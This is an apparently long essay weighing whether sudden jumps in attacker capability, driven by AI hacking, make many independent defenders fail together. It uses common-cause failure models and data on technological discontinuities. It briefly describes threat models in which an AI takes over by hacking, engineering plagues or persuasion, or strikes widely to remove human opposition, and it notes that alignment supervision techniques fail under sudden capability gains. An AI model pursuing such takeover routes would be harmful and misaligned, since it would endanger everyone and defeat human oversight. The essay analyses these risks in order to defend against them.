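# Sudden jumps in attacker capability as a common cause of failure across independent defenders

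## The argument and the reply to it

Distributed defence is the protection of a society against a dangerous technology by many separate actors, each guarding itself, with no central authority. Its supporters expect some actors to fail from time to time and rely on the others to keep working. Artificial intelligence has made the idea disputed. AI systems have become good at finding and using flaws in software, and many people who study AI risk worry that later systems will also help attackers design pathogens or deceive large numbers of people. Critics of distributed defence object that a large, sudden rise in what attackers can do would beat most defenders at about the same time, so having many of them would give little protection.

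### Many defenders or one authority

The defenders are mostly ordinary institutions. A browser maker searches its code for flaws and sends updates to its users. A hospital keeps copies of its patient records, separates its scanners from the public internet and stocks masks. A state health agency tests wastewater for new viruses and warns clinics when it finds one. A firm runs its own AI model to review its code and watch its network for intruders. None of them takes orders from the others or needs their permission to improve. If criminals lock up the hospital's records, the hospital in the next town still admits patients, and its staff now know what to look for.

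Central control means that one authority, or a small group, restricts who can build or use a dangerous capability. The argument for it is that an attacker who never obtains the capability cannot use it on anyone, however weak the target. A mild, voluntary example is the AI company Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to release its model Mythos to the public, though according to the essay *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, the cost of running the model may explain the refusal as well as caution does. A stronger form is the proposal for a multinational consortium to build the most advanced AI on the world's behalf. The most extreme form is a hypothetical scenario in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret in real time.

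Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain and probably the best-known advocate of distributed defence, warns against both the consortium and the tag in his writings. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2024 that putting all the power into one organisation would create a Big Brother from which nobody could escape. He also thinks that danger often starts at the centre, and gives Covid as an example. In his view, research that several governments funded may have caused the pandemic, and the World Health Organization then took years to acknowledge that the virus travels through the air. The claim about the pandemic's origin is contested, but the general point does not depend on it, since an authority that holds a dangerous capability can misuse it, lose it or misjudge it.

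Buterin also offered some evidence of public opinion from online polls he ran, which asked whether people would rather have one body monopolise advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it. The majority chose the wait in all nine cases. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, sympathised with the result but pointed to a selection effect, since people who follow the founder of a decentralised currency already tend to dislike centralised solutions.

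### Buterin's programme

Buterin set out his position in November 2023 in "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it is harmful, but he wanted to speed up the technologies that make it easier to protect people, rather than those that make it easier to attack them. He named the programme d/acc, in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words. Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), defines it as "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means choosing which technologies to speed up instead of speeding up all of them.

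Buterin links defence to decentralisation for a political reason. He argues that where attack is easy, people live under constant threat until someone strong offers to protect them and ends up ruling them. Where defence is easy, small, free communities can survive without a protector, and his favourite example is mountainous Switzerland. He therefore prefers tools that ordinary people and local institutions can control directly: secure computers, vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions, filtered indoor air, and systems that help readers judge whether a claim is true. He groups these under physical, biological, cyber and information defence. Three of these categories match ways he thinks an AI might take over the world: hacking computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another.

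A story in the 2025 essay shows how the parts should work together. In 2042 a new virus reaches a city. Pocket air testers receive an update that lets them detect it, and instructions for a vaccine are due within weeks. At first most people do nothing and rely mainly on the air filters already in their buildings. Over the following weeks about 60% follow a basic protocol of putting on a mask when the tester beeps and staying at home if they test positive. Two months later the outbreak is over. The 60% figure is fictional, but the mechanism is sound epidemiology. An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so partial protection can be enough. Many other threats have no such threshold. For example, good locks on 60% of the houses in a street do not stop a burglar from entering the rest.

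Buterin accepts some restrictions. He found one criticism of his first essay most compelling. People in AI safety said that d/acc would be fine with fifty years to prepare, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, another three after that. He answered with two measures. The first is legal liability, which he would place mainly on users of AI, and possibly also on the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while doing catastrophic harm, so that they have a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would support a worldwide capability to cut available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips might, for instance, need new signatures every week from three major international bodies to keep running. Such a pause would be central control in the ordinary sense, although it would apply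 to everyone equally. Buterin calls both measures temporary because a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do about five years earlier, so the delay would help only if defenders used it.

### Flaws and fixes

Much of the dispute concerns computer security, where a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owner means to forbid. An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of software, for taking advantage of one. A patch is the maker's fix for the flaw.

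A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had zero days to fix. An N-day is a vulnerability that was disclosed N days ago but remains on some machines because their owners have not yet installed the patch. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given machine. A browser that updates itself may close the gap within days, while a hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve the change.

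An N-day mainly endangers defenders who are slow to patch, while a zero-day endangers even prompt defenders because no patch exists yet. A zero-day is roughly like a new virus that no existing vaccine covers, and an N-day is roughly like the same virus in the months when a vaccine exists but has not reached everyone.

### The objection

Critics have mostly published the objection in pieces. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion.

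1. Attacker capability can jump.
2. The jump defeats many defenders, because they share weaknesses or because all of them fall below the new level.
3. Defenders cannot respond in time.
4. The attacker can use the jump widely, and will.

Therefore failures arrive together, and the number of defenders does not protect.

Attacker capability means how strong a defence an attacker can defeat, and a defender's strength is the attacker capability at which that defender starts to fail. When attackers improve a little, they beat only the weakest defenders. A capability jump is a rise that is large compared with the spread of defenders' strengths and fast compared with the time they need to respond. The same improvement can therefore be a jump for a group of similar hospitals and a modest rise for a more varied group. A jump may be narrow, improving one technique, or general, improving many kinds of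 attack at once. Buterin himself has worried about a "step function", in which whoever first finds some great improvement pulls away from everyone else. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay also on Schneier's website, describes AI agents getting better at every phase of a cyberattack, faster than most people expected. That would make the rise general but not necessarily a jump, because people can also fail to foresee a steady rise.

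Defenders can then fail together in two ways, both of which engineers would call a common-cause failure, meaning several failures from one shared cause. The hospital, the health agency and the firm may all depend on one operating system, so a single flaw exposes all three. Or they may share only the standard they built their defences to, which was enough to stop human criminals of ordinary skill, and a new attacker outclasses every defence of that standard. Using different software helps against a shared flaw but does little when every defender is too weak.

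The claim about time applies most widely. A defender must notice an attack, understand it, find a fix and put it in place, and earlier dangers usually left time for all of that. Nielsen calls this pattern a governance feedback loop. As acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer grew worse, people responded harder and brought the damage under control. His main worry about d/acc is a danger too fast for this loop. He imagines "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and that anyone could make easily once they knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he thinks it is a good start but does not address the main long-run problem, which is how to avoid learning them. Most critics don't need so extreme a case, because the objection succeeds whenever the fix arrives after most of the damage.

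The last premise is about both means and motive. Software that attacks without human help can work on many targets at once, so the supply of skilled people no longer limits the attacker. But not every attacker wants to hit everyone. A thief needs victims who can still pay, whereas a state at war, or an AI system trying to remove human opposition, might prefer to strike as widely as possible. Critics doubt any promise that good AI will hold off bad AI. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks who guarantees that the defensive AI finds every path before the attacking AI does, and who guarantees that it defends everyone.

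The conclusion needs all four premises. If capability climbs in small steps, the weakest defenders fall first and the others learn from them. If an attacker stops at a few victims, most defenders are left standing, even if it could have beaten them all. The conclusion alone does not favour central control. A single authority can also fall to a jump, and Buterin would add that it may be the source of one. An advocate of central control must also argue that the authority would reliably keep the capability from attackers for as long as the danger lasts.

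### The reply

Supporters of the distributed approach can answer each point, starting with the variety among defenders. The browser maker employs specialists who mainly look for flaws, the health agency can fall back on telephones and paper for a while, and the firm may have built its systems from parts that the hospital has never used. If strengths are spread widely enough, many defenders will keep functioning even after a large rise in attacker capability.

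They add that the jump strengthens defenders too. An AI model that can find a flaw for a thief can also find it for the browser maker, who has the source code, the authority to change it and a way to send the fix to every user. Buterin relies heavily on this point. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, he responded in May 2026 to the claim that AI-assisted bug finding will make secure code impossible by saying that he was much more optimistic. His main reason was formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Testing covers only the cases somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every case the specification describes. Buterin reasons that if AI can prove hard theorems, it can also prove that a complicated program is secure.

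CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, from September 2026, reports that Buterin called cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring", but only once people organise themselves to make it so. He admitted that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still leave out something important. He also mentioned that almost 90% of his wealth is in cryptocurrency, which shows that he believes his claim but also gives him a reason to want others to believe it.

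Buterin's optimism depends on defenders having time to prepare. Faridi's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Argues AI Is Undermining Crypto Security Assumptions* reports a keynote in which he said that AI is invalidating long-held assumptions about security. According to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, from October 2026, he wants the world to have as much time as possible to check old code and verify new code before the most powerful attacks arrive. For that reason he backed the Chinese developer Moonshot AI when it deliberately left advanced offensive skills out of the training data of its model Kimi 3.1. He would rather limit what a model can do than who may use it, because he fears a society in which people's access depends on their credentials and nationality. Limiting the models themselves gives defenders time without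 a central gatekeeper, provided that the other leading developers do the same.

Attackers also have to prepare for each new kind of target, and reusing one method on thousands of machines gives people thousands of chances to notice it. The first victims then alert the rest, the software's maker writes a patch, and the method loses its value. An attacker who wants to keep using a zero-day therefore has a reason to use it sparingly.

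If all this holds, losses stay bounded and local. The reply allows for serious failures, provided that few enough happen at once for the survivors to help. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a far larger threat, a published scenario in which superhuman AI could annihilate humanity by 2030. The requirement for a hospital is more modest. When its systems go down, neighbouring hospitals must be able to take its patients, and the people who repair its machines must not be repairing everyone else's in the same week.

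## How one jump makes separate failures arrive together

When one hospital's computers go down, the risk to the hospital in the next town depends on the cause. A burst pipe or a careless employee in one building does not affect the other. A flaw in software that both hospitals run may well affect both, and so may an attacker who has become too strong for either of them. Each hospital may fail equally often in all of these cases, so a typical hospital's failure record is a poor guide to how many will be down in the same week.

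### Independent, common-cause and cascading failure

Two failures are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their probabilities, so if each of two hospitals has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, both fail in about one month out of 10,000. In a common-cause failure, one event or defect defeats several defenders directly, and multiplying their probabilities gives far too low a figure. In a cascading failure, one defender's collapse causes the next. Suppose ten hospitals serve a region, each at 85% of capacity. If one closes and its patients go to the other nine, those hospitals run at about 94%. If two close, the remaining eight would need to run at 106% of capacity, so some start turning patients away even though they were never attacked.

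Engineers have studied shared failures since the 1970s, mostly for nuclear plants, because a backup component is little use if it fails along with the component it backs up. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the field has no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure. They regard one that Smith and Watson proposed in 1980 as perhaps the most comprehensive. Under it, the failures must come from a single underlying defect or physical phenomenon, must be "first-in-line", which rules out cascades, and must fall within a critical period, such as the time an aeroplane is in the air. If the same bad part stops one engine on Monday and another on Friday, but a mechanic repairs the first before the second fails, the plane never loses both at once. For hospitals, the critical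 period is roughly the time it takes to get the systems running again.

The remedies differ too. Spare beds stop a cascade but do little against a flaw that shuts every hospital in the region, since the beds are in hospitals that have also closed. Varied software helps against the shared flaw but does nothing for a hospital overwhelmed by its neighbour's patients. One attack can also cause both kinds of failure, because in the region with ten hospitals, defeating two is enough to strain the other eight with the extra patients.

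Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause, the most basic thing that went wrong, and a coupling factor, the property that exposes several components to it. Their coupling factors include shared design, software, staff, procedures and location. If a flaw in an operating system closes three hospitals, the flaw is the root cause and their shared use of that system is the coupling factor. When an attacker outclasses every defender, the root cause is the attacker's improvement and the coupling factor is the common standard of the defences. Rausand and Lundteigen also distinguish a sudden shock from a stress, such as heat or vibration, that rises gradually and wears components down. A capability jump resembles the shock, while steady improvement in attackers resembles the stress.

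The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components that usually share a mission, a manufacturer, a maintenance regime or an environment. When inspectors find that a plant has neglected one component, the NRC also adjusts the estimated chance that its whole group fails, because the same neglect could have affected the others. In the NRC's experience, this adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of a finding's seriousness. But the NRC warns in a report on its own guidance that uncertainty about common causes can also lead to overestimates. Two particular difficulties are drawing the boundaries of the groups and judging failures that cross from one reactor to another. Critics of distributed defence can also overestimate shared risk if they treat a hospital, a health agency and a software firm as one group only because they all use computers.

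### Three alarms and the beta factor

The beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, is the simplest way to quantify shared causes of failure. It is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other components. Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries.

If a building has three fire alarms that each fail 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000,000. If beta is instead 0.1, a tenth of each alarm's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three. The building is then without any alarm about 1 time in 1,000, a thousand times more often than if the failures were independent. Nearly all of that danger comes from the shared cause, because each alarm fails through a fault of its own only 0.9% of the time, and three such faults coincide less than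 1 time in 1,000,000.

Adding alarms beyond the second barely helps. One alarm fails 10 times in 1,000, two fail together 1.08 times, three fail together 1.0007 times, and with four or more the figure stays at about 1. An owner who already has two alarms gains much more by removing whatever they share, such as a power supply.

The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist that puts beta between 1% and 10% for sensors, and between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that process their signals. Even at 1%, all three alarms would fail together 1 time in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independent ones. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, gives more weight to operating procedures than to any other item, including physical separation and similarity of design. If that carries over to computer security, two hospitals that run different software but follow the same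 procedures may be less independent than they look. But Humphreys's weights are all expert judgements, and Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores in IEC 61508 seem arbitrary and are unexplained.

The beta factor also rests on the crude assumption that a shared cause always disables every component. This suits a power cut but is too pessimistic for an attack that some defenders stop, even if most fail. The binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, fits such attacks better. In that model, shocks arrive at random, and each component exposed to a shock has some chance of surviving it. Applying the model to attacks still requires working out that chance from the strengths of the attacker and the defenders.

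### Defenders who share only an attacker

Suppose defender strength and attacker capability, C, are measured on the same scale, and a defender fails when C exceeds its strength. Nobody knows the exact strength of each defender, but suppose the overall distribution of strengths is known. Then p(C), the share of defenders whose strength is below C, is also the probability that a randomly chosen defender fails when attacker capability is C.

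Assume that the defenders chose their suppliers, staff and defences separately, so that one defender's strength is no clue to another's. If the attacker's capability, C, were known, their failures would be independent. But C is uncertain, and all the defenders face the same C. The higher it is, the more likely each of them is to fail, so they will tend to fail together even if they have nothing in common except the attacker.

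The size of the effect takes four steps to derive.

1. Let m be the average of p(C) over all the values that C might take. This is the overall probability that a given defender fails.
2. At any particular C, the probability that two given defenders both fail is p(C) times p(C). The overall probability that both fail is the average of p(C)² over the possible values of C.
3. If the failures were independent, the probability of both would be m². The average of p(C)² exceeds m² by an amount that statisticians call the variance of p(C), written Var p(C), which measures how much p(C) moves around as C changes. This excess is the covariance of the two failures.
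4. To turn a covariance into a correlation, divide it by the variance of a single outcome. For something that happens with probability m and otherwise does not, that variance is m(1 − m).

So the failure correlation is Var p(C) / (m(1 − m)).

The formula comes from banking, where lenders worry about many borrowers defaulting in the same year. Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, set out two ways of modelling this. In one, a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below a threshold, usually its debts. In the other, the state of the economy fixes each company's probability of default, and given that probability the companies default independently. Frey and McNeil proved that the two are equivalent whenever the asset values are independent once the state of the economy is known. A defender's margin of strength over the attacker corresponds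 to a company's margin of assets over debts, and attacker capability corresponds to the economy. (Software engineers use closely related mathematics for separately written programs that fail on the same inputs.)

The correlation is zero if p(C) is the same whatever the attacker does, and it reaches 1 if p(C) is always either 0 or 1, so that each period everyone fails or nobody does. Lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology compare this extreme to the passengers of an aeroplane, who all die in a crash or all arrive. The correlation can never be negative in the model, which does not account for an attacker's limited time. In reality it sometimes could be, for instance if a small gang is so busy with one hospital that it leaves the next one alone.

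### A worked example

Suppose that the strengths of 1,000 defenders follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of them fall between 85 and 115. The attacker's strength is 70 with probability 95% and 130 with probability 5%. These numbers are invented, and whether real attackers make jumps this large is an empirical question.

An attacker at 70 is two standard deviations below the average defender and defeats about 2.3% of defenders. An attacker at 130 is two standard deviations above the average and defeats about 97.7%. The overall failure probability m is therefore 0.95 × 0.023 + 0.05 × 0.977, or about 7%. The variance of p(C) is 0.95 × 0.05 × (0.977 − 0.023)², or about 0.043. Dividing it by m(1 − m), about 0.066, gives a correlation of about 0.66. The table compares these results with those for a group with the same average strength and twice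 the spread.

| | Standard deviation 15 | Standard deviation 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among 1,000 when the attacker stands at 70 | 23 | 159 |
| Failures among 1,000 when the attacker stands at 130 | 977 | 841 |
| Average share that fails | 7% | 19% |
| Failure correlation | 0.66 | 0.14 |

In the group with the narrower spread, where the correlation is 0.66, a given defender has a 7% chance of failing. Learning that another defender, picked at random, has failed raises that chance to 68%, because the failure strongly suggests that the attacker has reached 130. In the group with the wider spread, the same information raises the chance only from 19% to 31%. Many defenders there fail even without a jump, so one more failure is weaker evidence that a jump has happened.

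The 7% average is also a poor guide to how many defenders fail in any one period. If failures were independent, about 70 of the 1,000 defenders would fail in each period, and the count would rarely fall outside 45 to 95. In the example, the count is close to 23 in most periods, close to 977 in a few, and almost never close to 70. An insurer or health ministry that kept enough capacity for 70 failures would have about three times what it needed in most periods and less than a tenth of what it needed when the jump came.

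The jump defeats the same proportion of a larger group, or about 9,770 of 10,000 defenders. Frey and McNeil proved the corresponding result for loans. Once a portfolio is large, its losses in a bad year grow in proportion to its size, and adding more loans of the same kind doesn't diversify it further. They add that this result can be used to justify part of the Basel II rules on how much capital banks must hold.

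### What the correlation does not measure

The correlation between failures depends on uncertainty about the attacker as well as on the defenders, so it can be low when the danger is great. If the jump has already happened and everyone knows the attacker's capability is 130, the variance of p(C) is zero and so is the correlation, yet 977 defenders still fail, technically independently of one another. If the jump has a probability of 1% instead of 5%, the correlation falls from 0.66 to 0.29, but the jump would still defeat 977 defenders. A hospital administrator needs to know how many neighbours would withstand a jump, and the correlation alone does not show that.

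Past records may not reveal the risk of a jump either. If the 5% chance in the example is annual, there is a 60% chance that a decade passes without a jump. About 23 defenders would fail in each year of such a decade, and a statistician studying the records would find that the failures were independent and conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that the group was safe.

Banks have a milder form of this problem. Frey and McNeil say credit models are extremely difficult to calibrate because good data on losses are scarce, and warn that small changes to the parameters for dependence can greatly alter the estimated chance of a very large loss. In earlier work with Mark Nyfeler, they kept the correlations between companies' assets fixed but replaced the usual bell-curve model with one in which a single random shock magnifies the movements of all the companies' asset values at once, and many more companies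 defaulted together. Frey and McNeil also found that four common models with the same average default rate and the same correlation between defaults gave nearly the same answers until about the worst 1% of outcomes. This is good enough for most lenders, but it helps much less with a capability jump that comes less than once in a hundred years, because such a jump lies in the range where the models disagree.

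Ansari and Lütkebohmert (2024), in *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk*, try to rely less on any one model. They keep the assumptions that defaults are independent once a common risk factor is known and that a worse value of the factor makes defaults more likely, and they derive bounds on the risk without assuming a bell curve. The threshold model satisfies both assumptions, since a stronger attacker never makes a defender safer. The objection to distributed defence therefore does not depend on the bell curve, although the figures of 977 and 841 do.

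### Diversity of strength

In the table, the wider spread of strengths cuts the correlation from 0.66 to 0.14, and 159 defenders survive the jump instead of 23. Supporters of distributed defence can fairly claim this as an advantage of variety. But the average share that fails rises from 7% to 19%. Average strength is the same in both groups, so some defenders can be stronger only if others are weaker. The weaker ones fail in ordinary times, when 159 defenders fail instead of 23.

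One better way to add variety is to leave 900 of the original defenders as they were and strengthen the other 100 until their average is 160. The jump now defeats 882 defenders instead of 977, so 118 survive, and the number that fail in ordinary times drops slightly, from 23 to 20. The correlation falls only from 0.66 to 0.59. Judged by correlation, this would look like a poor investment, but it produces five times as many survivors and leaves no defender worse off. It does cost money, and somebody has to decide which 100 hospitals or laboratories to strengthen.

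However varied the defenders are, a strong enough attacker can still defeat nearly all of them. An attacker at 160 defeats 977 of the group with standard deviation 30, just as an attacker at 130 does in the original group. Supporters of distributed defence therefore need some idea of how capable attackers are likely to become.

The speed of the rise matters as well as its size. If attacker capability climbs from 70 to 130 in six steps of 10, and the original defenders raise their average strength by 10 after each step, then each step cuts their average lead from 30 points to 20. About 91 of the 1,000 are beaten before the group catches up. The attacker still ends at 130, but never defeats more than about 91 defenders at a time. This arithmetic supports the critics if the rise is sudden, and Buterin's programme if defenders can be made to improve as quickly as attackers do.

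### Diversity of kind

A single number for attacker capability works for a general jump, but a separate number for capability against each design is more accurate for a narrow one, such as a new way into one operating system or around one brand of filter.

Suppose the 1,000 defenders are split into four groups of 250, each relying on a different design, with strengths spread as in the original example. A narrow jump raises the attacker's capability to 130 against one design and leaves it at 70 against the other three. The attacker then defeats about 244 defenders in the exposed group and 17 elsewhere, for a total of 261. A general jump raises the attacker's capability to 130 against all four designs. The attacker then defeats 977 defenders, the same number as if the hospitals had all bought identical systems. Unusually strong defenders may survive either type of jump.

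The chance that all four designs face a jump in the same year therefore depends heavily on how many jumps are general. Suppose each design has a 5% chance of facing a jump in a given year. If every jump is narrow and they come independently, all four designs face one in the same year about once in 160,000 years. If a tenth of the jumps that each design faces are general, this happens about once in 200 years. The calculation is the same as for the three alarms, with general jumps as the shared cause. In years without a general jump, however, variety makes it more likely that at least one group faces a jump, because four designs offer four chances for a narrow one. If all jumps are narrow, at least one of the four groups faces one in about 19% of years, compared with 5% if everyone uses the same design.

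Whether a jump is general also depends on which defences one compares. An AI model that finds flaws in any program is general across operating systems, because switching between them offers little protection. The same model may be narrow for a health agency that can work by telephone and on paper.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and asked which conditions would cause several of them to fail at once. They distinguish specific failure modes, which affect a few closely related techniques, from general ones, which affect techniques that may be built very differently. One of their general failure modes is extreme or sudden progress in AI capability. They judge that it threatens four of the seven techniques, leaves two unaffected, and has an unclear effect on the last.

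Training a model on human ratings of its answers breaks down once the model's work is too advanced for people to judge, however gradually it got there. Using a weaker AI system to supervise the training of a stronger one can work when progress is gradual, because each generation can supervise the next, but a large leap between generations may leave the supervisor too far behind to give useful feedback. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and a different choice of techniques would have given different counts. Still, it shows that techniques with different mechanisms can share a weakness to sudden progress, so a developer who relies on several of them has less protection than their number suggests.

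### When failing together is better

Correlated failure is not always bad. If 100 defenders each fail 1% of the time, one fails on average, whether or not their failures are correlated. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one defender fails is 63%, and the chance that all of them fail is negligible (10⁻²⁰⁰). If the failures are perfectly correlated, either all the defenders fail or none does, so both chances are 1%.

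Suppose the 100 defenders are laboratories that store a dangerous virus, and a thief who gets into any of them can start a pandemic. This is a weakest-link harm, because a single breach is enough to cause catastrophe. Perfect correlation is far better in this case, since it cuts the chance of disaster from 63% to 1%. If the defenders are hospitals, the harm is survivor-dependent, because recovery needs open hospitals to take the patients. The region can cope with one closure but not with a hundred, so independence is far better.

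Many harms fall between the two, and the useful test is whether each additional failure does more damage than the one before. With stolen patient records, it often doesn't. If each theft harms only that hospital's patients, the expected damage is the same whether the thefts come one at a time or all at once. If instead the damage grows with the square of the number of failures, as it might when closed hospitals overload open ones, the expected damage from the 100 defenders is about 2 units under independence and 100 under perfect correlation. Ansari and Lütkebohmert compare loan portfolios using a mathematical version of this test, called convex order. When one portfolio's losses rank above another's in this order, the two have the same average loss, but the first is worse for anyone whose harm grows faster than the losses do.

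Distributed defence suits survivor-dependent harms, and its supporters mostly use examples of that kind. But Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" are close to the weakest-link extreme. If eight billion people each independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of using such a recipe, the chance that nobody used one would be about 1 in 3,000. If one use is enough to end civilisation, the protection would have to work everywhere.

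When the harm depends on how many defenders survive, having more defenders helps somewhat even in a jump. In the original example, the attacker at 130 defeats each defender with a probability of 97.7%. A group of 10 then loses everyone 79% of the time and a group of 100 does so 10% of the time. A group of 1,000 almost never does, since about 23 of its members are likely to be strong enough to survive. A few survivors may be enough to preserve a vaccine design or a clean copy of essential software, but they are far too few to treat everyone's patients. Having more defenders doesn't help at all if defences have a ceiling below the attacker's strength. If nobody can build a defence stronger than 125, an attacker at 130 defeats all 1,000.

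### One strong guard

Suppose one guard protects all 1,000 institutions, with its strength drawn from the same bell curve as before. It fails 7% of the time, and every institution then loses. The average loss is the same as with 1,000 separate guards. But the single guard also fails in about 2.3% of ordinary periods, when separate guards would have lost only 23 institutions. It is therefore worse for survivor-dependent harm but much better for weakest-link harm, since at least one of 1,000 separate guards of this strength is defeated in practically every period.

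An advocate of central control will reply that a central guard would be stronger. With an average strength of 160, it would fail only about 0.1% of the time, even with the same 5% chance of a jump. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, makes a related argument about layers of protection around one target. An intelligent attacker with enough strength can get through any number of weaker layers with very little extra effort. No number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs would stop a state that has zero-day exploits, and OscarD thinks one highly secure layer would be better.

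The threshold model shows this effect when ten layers protect one target, each with a strength drawn from the original bell curve, and the attacker must defeat all ten. Each layer fails 7% of the time, so if the failures were independent, all ten would fail about once in 300 billion attempts. But the attacker at 130 gets through all ten 79% of the time, so the target falls in about 4% of attempts, compared with 7% for a single layer. Dung and Mai give a similar warning with a simpler case, in which ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, and once in ten cases if they are perfectly correlated.

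Another commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers do not choose between many weak barriers and one strong one. They want more than one of each barrier because any barrier can fail, and that is no reason to make each one weaker. OscarD answered that budgets are limited, so money spent on more layers cannot go to stronger ones. Each is right in some situations, depending on how much strength extra money buys. OscarD's essay lists diminishing returns as a reason for many layers, since the thousandth nuclear warhead adds much less deterrence than the tenth. If a central guard with the combined budget of 1,000 hospitals could reach a strength of 160, the case for it would be good. If the extra money bought only a few more points, the jump would defeat it almost as easily as it defeats the hospitals. A single guard is also a more valuable target, and attackers could concentrate on it instead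 of spreading their effort over 1,000 institutions. An attacker who reached 160 by doing so would defeat even a guard with a strength of 160 half the time.

Most proposals for central control would restrict the capability instead of guarding the targets. In the model, this makes the jump less likely but leaves the defenders unchanged. If an authority cut the probability of a jump from 5% to 1%, the average number of failures would drop from 70 to 32, but a jump that did occur would still defeat 977 defenders. The authority also has a threshold, like any defender. If it lost control of the capability 7% of the time, the same rate at which an ordinary defender fails, and each loss put attackers at 130, it would cause the jump more often than the 5% rate without it.

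## Whether attacker capability rises in jumps

In the worked example, attackers defeated nearly all the defenders when their capability jumped, but only a small share at a time when it rose in small steps. Critics of distributed defence therefore need evidence that attackers improve in large, fast jumps. Some of it comes from the history of other technologies, and more comes from tests that governments and companies ran in 2025 and 2026 of how well AI models can break into computers.

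### Buterin's three cases

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the danger depends on the shape of the growth. If all AI systems grow exponentially at the same rate, a system that is twice as capable as its rival stays twice as capable. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. For example, each system's percentage growth rate might be proportional to its capability, because better AI is better at improving AI. A leader that starts 25% ahead would then be twice as capable as the follower when the follower has grown to 2.5 times its original level, and three times as capable when the follower reaches 3.3 times.

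Buterin's worst case is a step function, in which someone finds a major improvement before anyone else, such as nanotechnology, a better algorithm or a way to multiply computing power by 100, and uses it to find all the other improvements first. The resulting system could then take over everything.

Buterin was thinking of rival AI systems, but a defender facing exponentially improving attackers keeps up only if it improves as fast as they do. A software firm that checks its code with every new AI model might manage that, but a hospital that renews its systems every two years will not. If attackers double their capability every eight months, they become eight times as capable between the hospital's upgrades, and if they double it every 4.7 months, about 34 times as capable. The hospital then faces something very like a sudden jump, even though the attackers improved smoothly.

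In the same 2024 interview, Buterin wondered whether AI had already made its big jump, since companies could learn only once that training a model was worth a billion dollars instead of a hundred. Progress in the year to March 2024 felt more incremental to him than in the year before, and he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI leads to an outcome as bad as extinction from about 10% to 8 or 9%. Hacking tests over the next two years gave little support to the idea of a slowdown.

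### Jumps in past technologies

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), Katja Grace and three colleagues asked how often technologies had suddenly advanced far faster than their past trends. They looked for likely breakthroughs, collected records of performance over time, and used each measure's past rate of improvement to calculate how many years early each new record arrived. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, the record came 95 years early, because the same gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. They called a jump of more than 100 years large, and called it robust if they judged that it clearly broke from the earlier trend.

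*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress on the earlier trend, and 15 had one equal to more than a century. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of messages across the ocean about 2,000 years ahead of its trend. Nuclear weapons put the energy in a given weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. Ten events abruptly and clearly added more progress than a century on the old trend, and together they affected 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

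That 32% is too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) had no formal procedure for choosing cases and acknowledged that its sample probably leans heavily towards large jumps. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. Its author supposed that closer investigation might confirm a third of those as large and robust, which would leave 8%. Even in AI Impacts' sample, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. Jumps do happen, but the next advance in a given technology usually won't be one.

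Two of the cases come from AI. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that many people regard as the start of the modern AI boom, wasn't a jump of that size either, though the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

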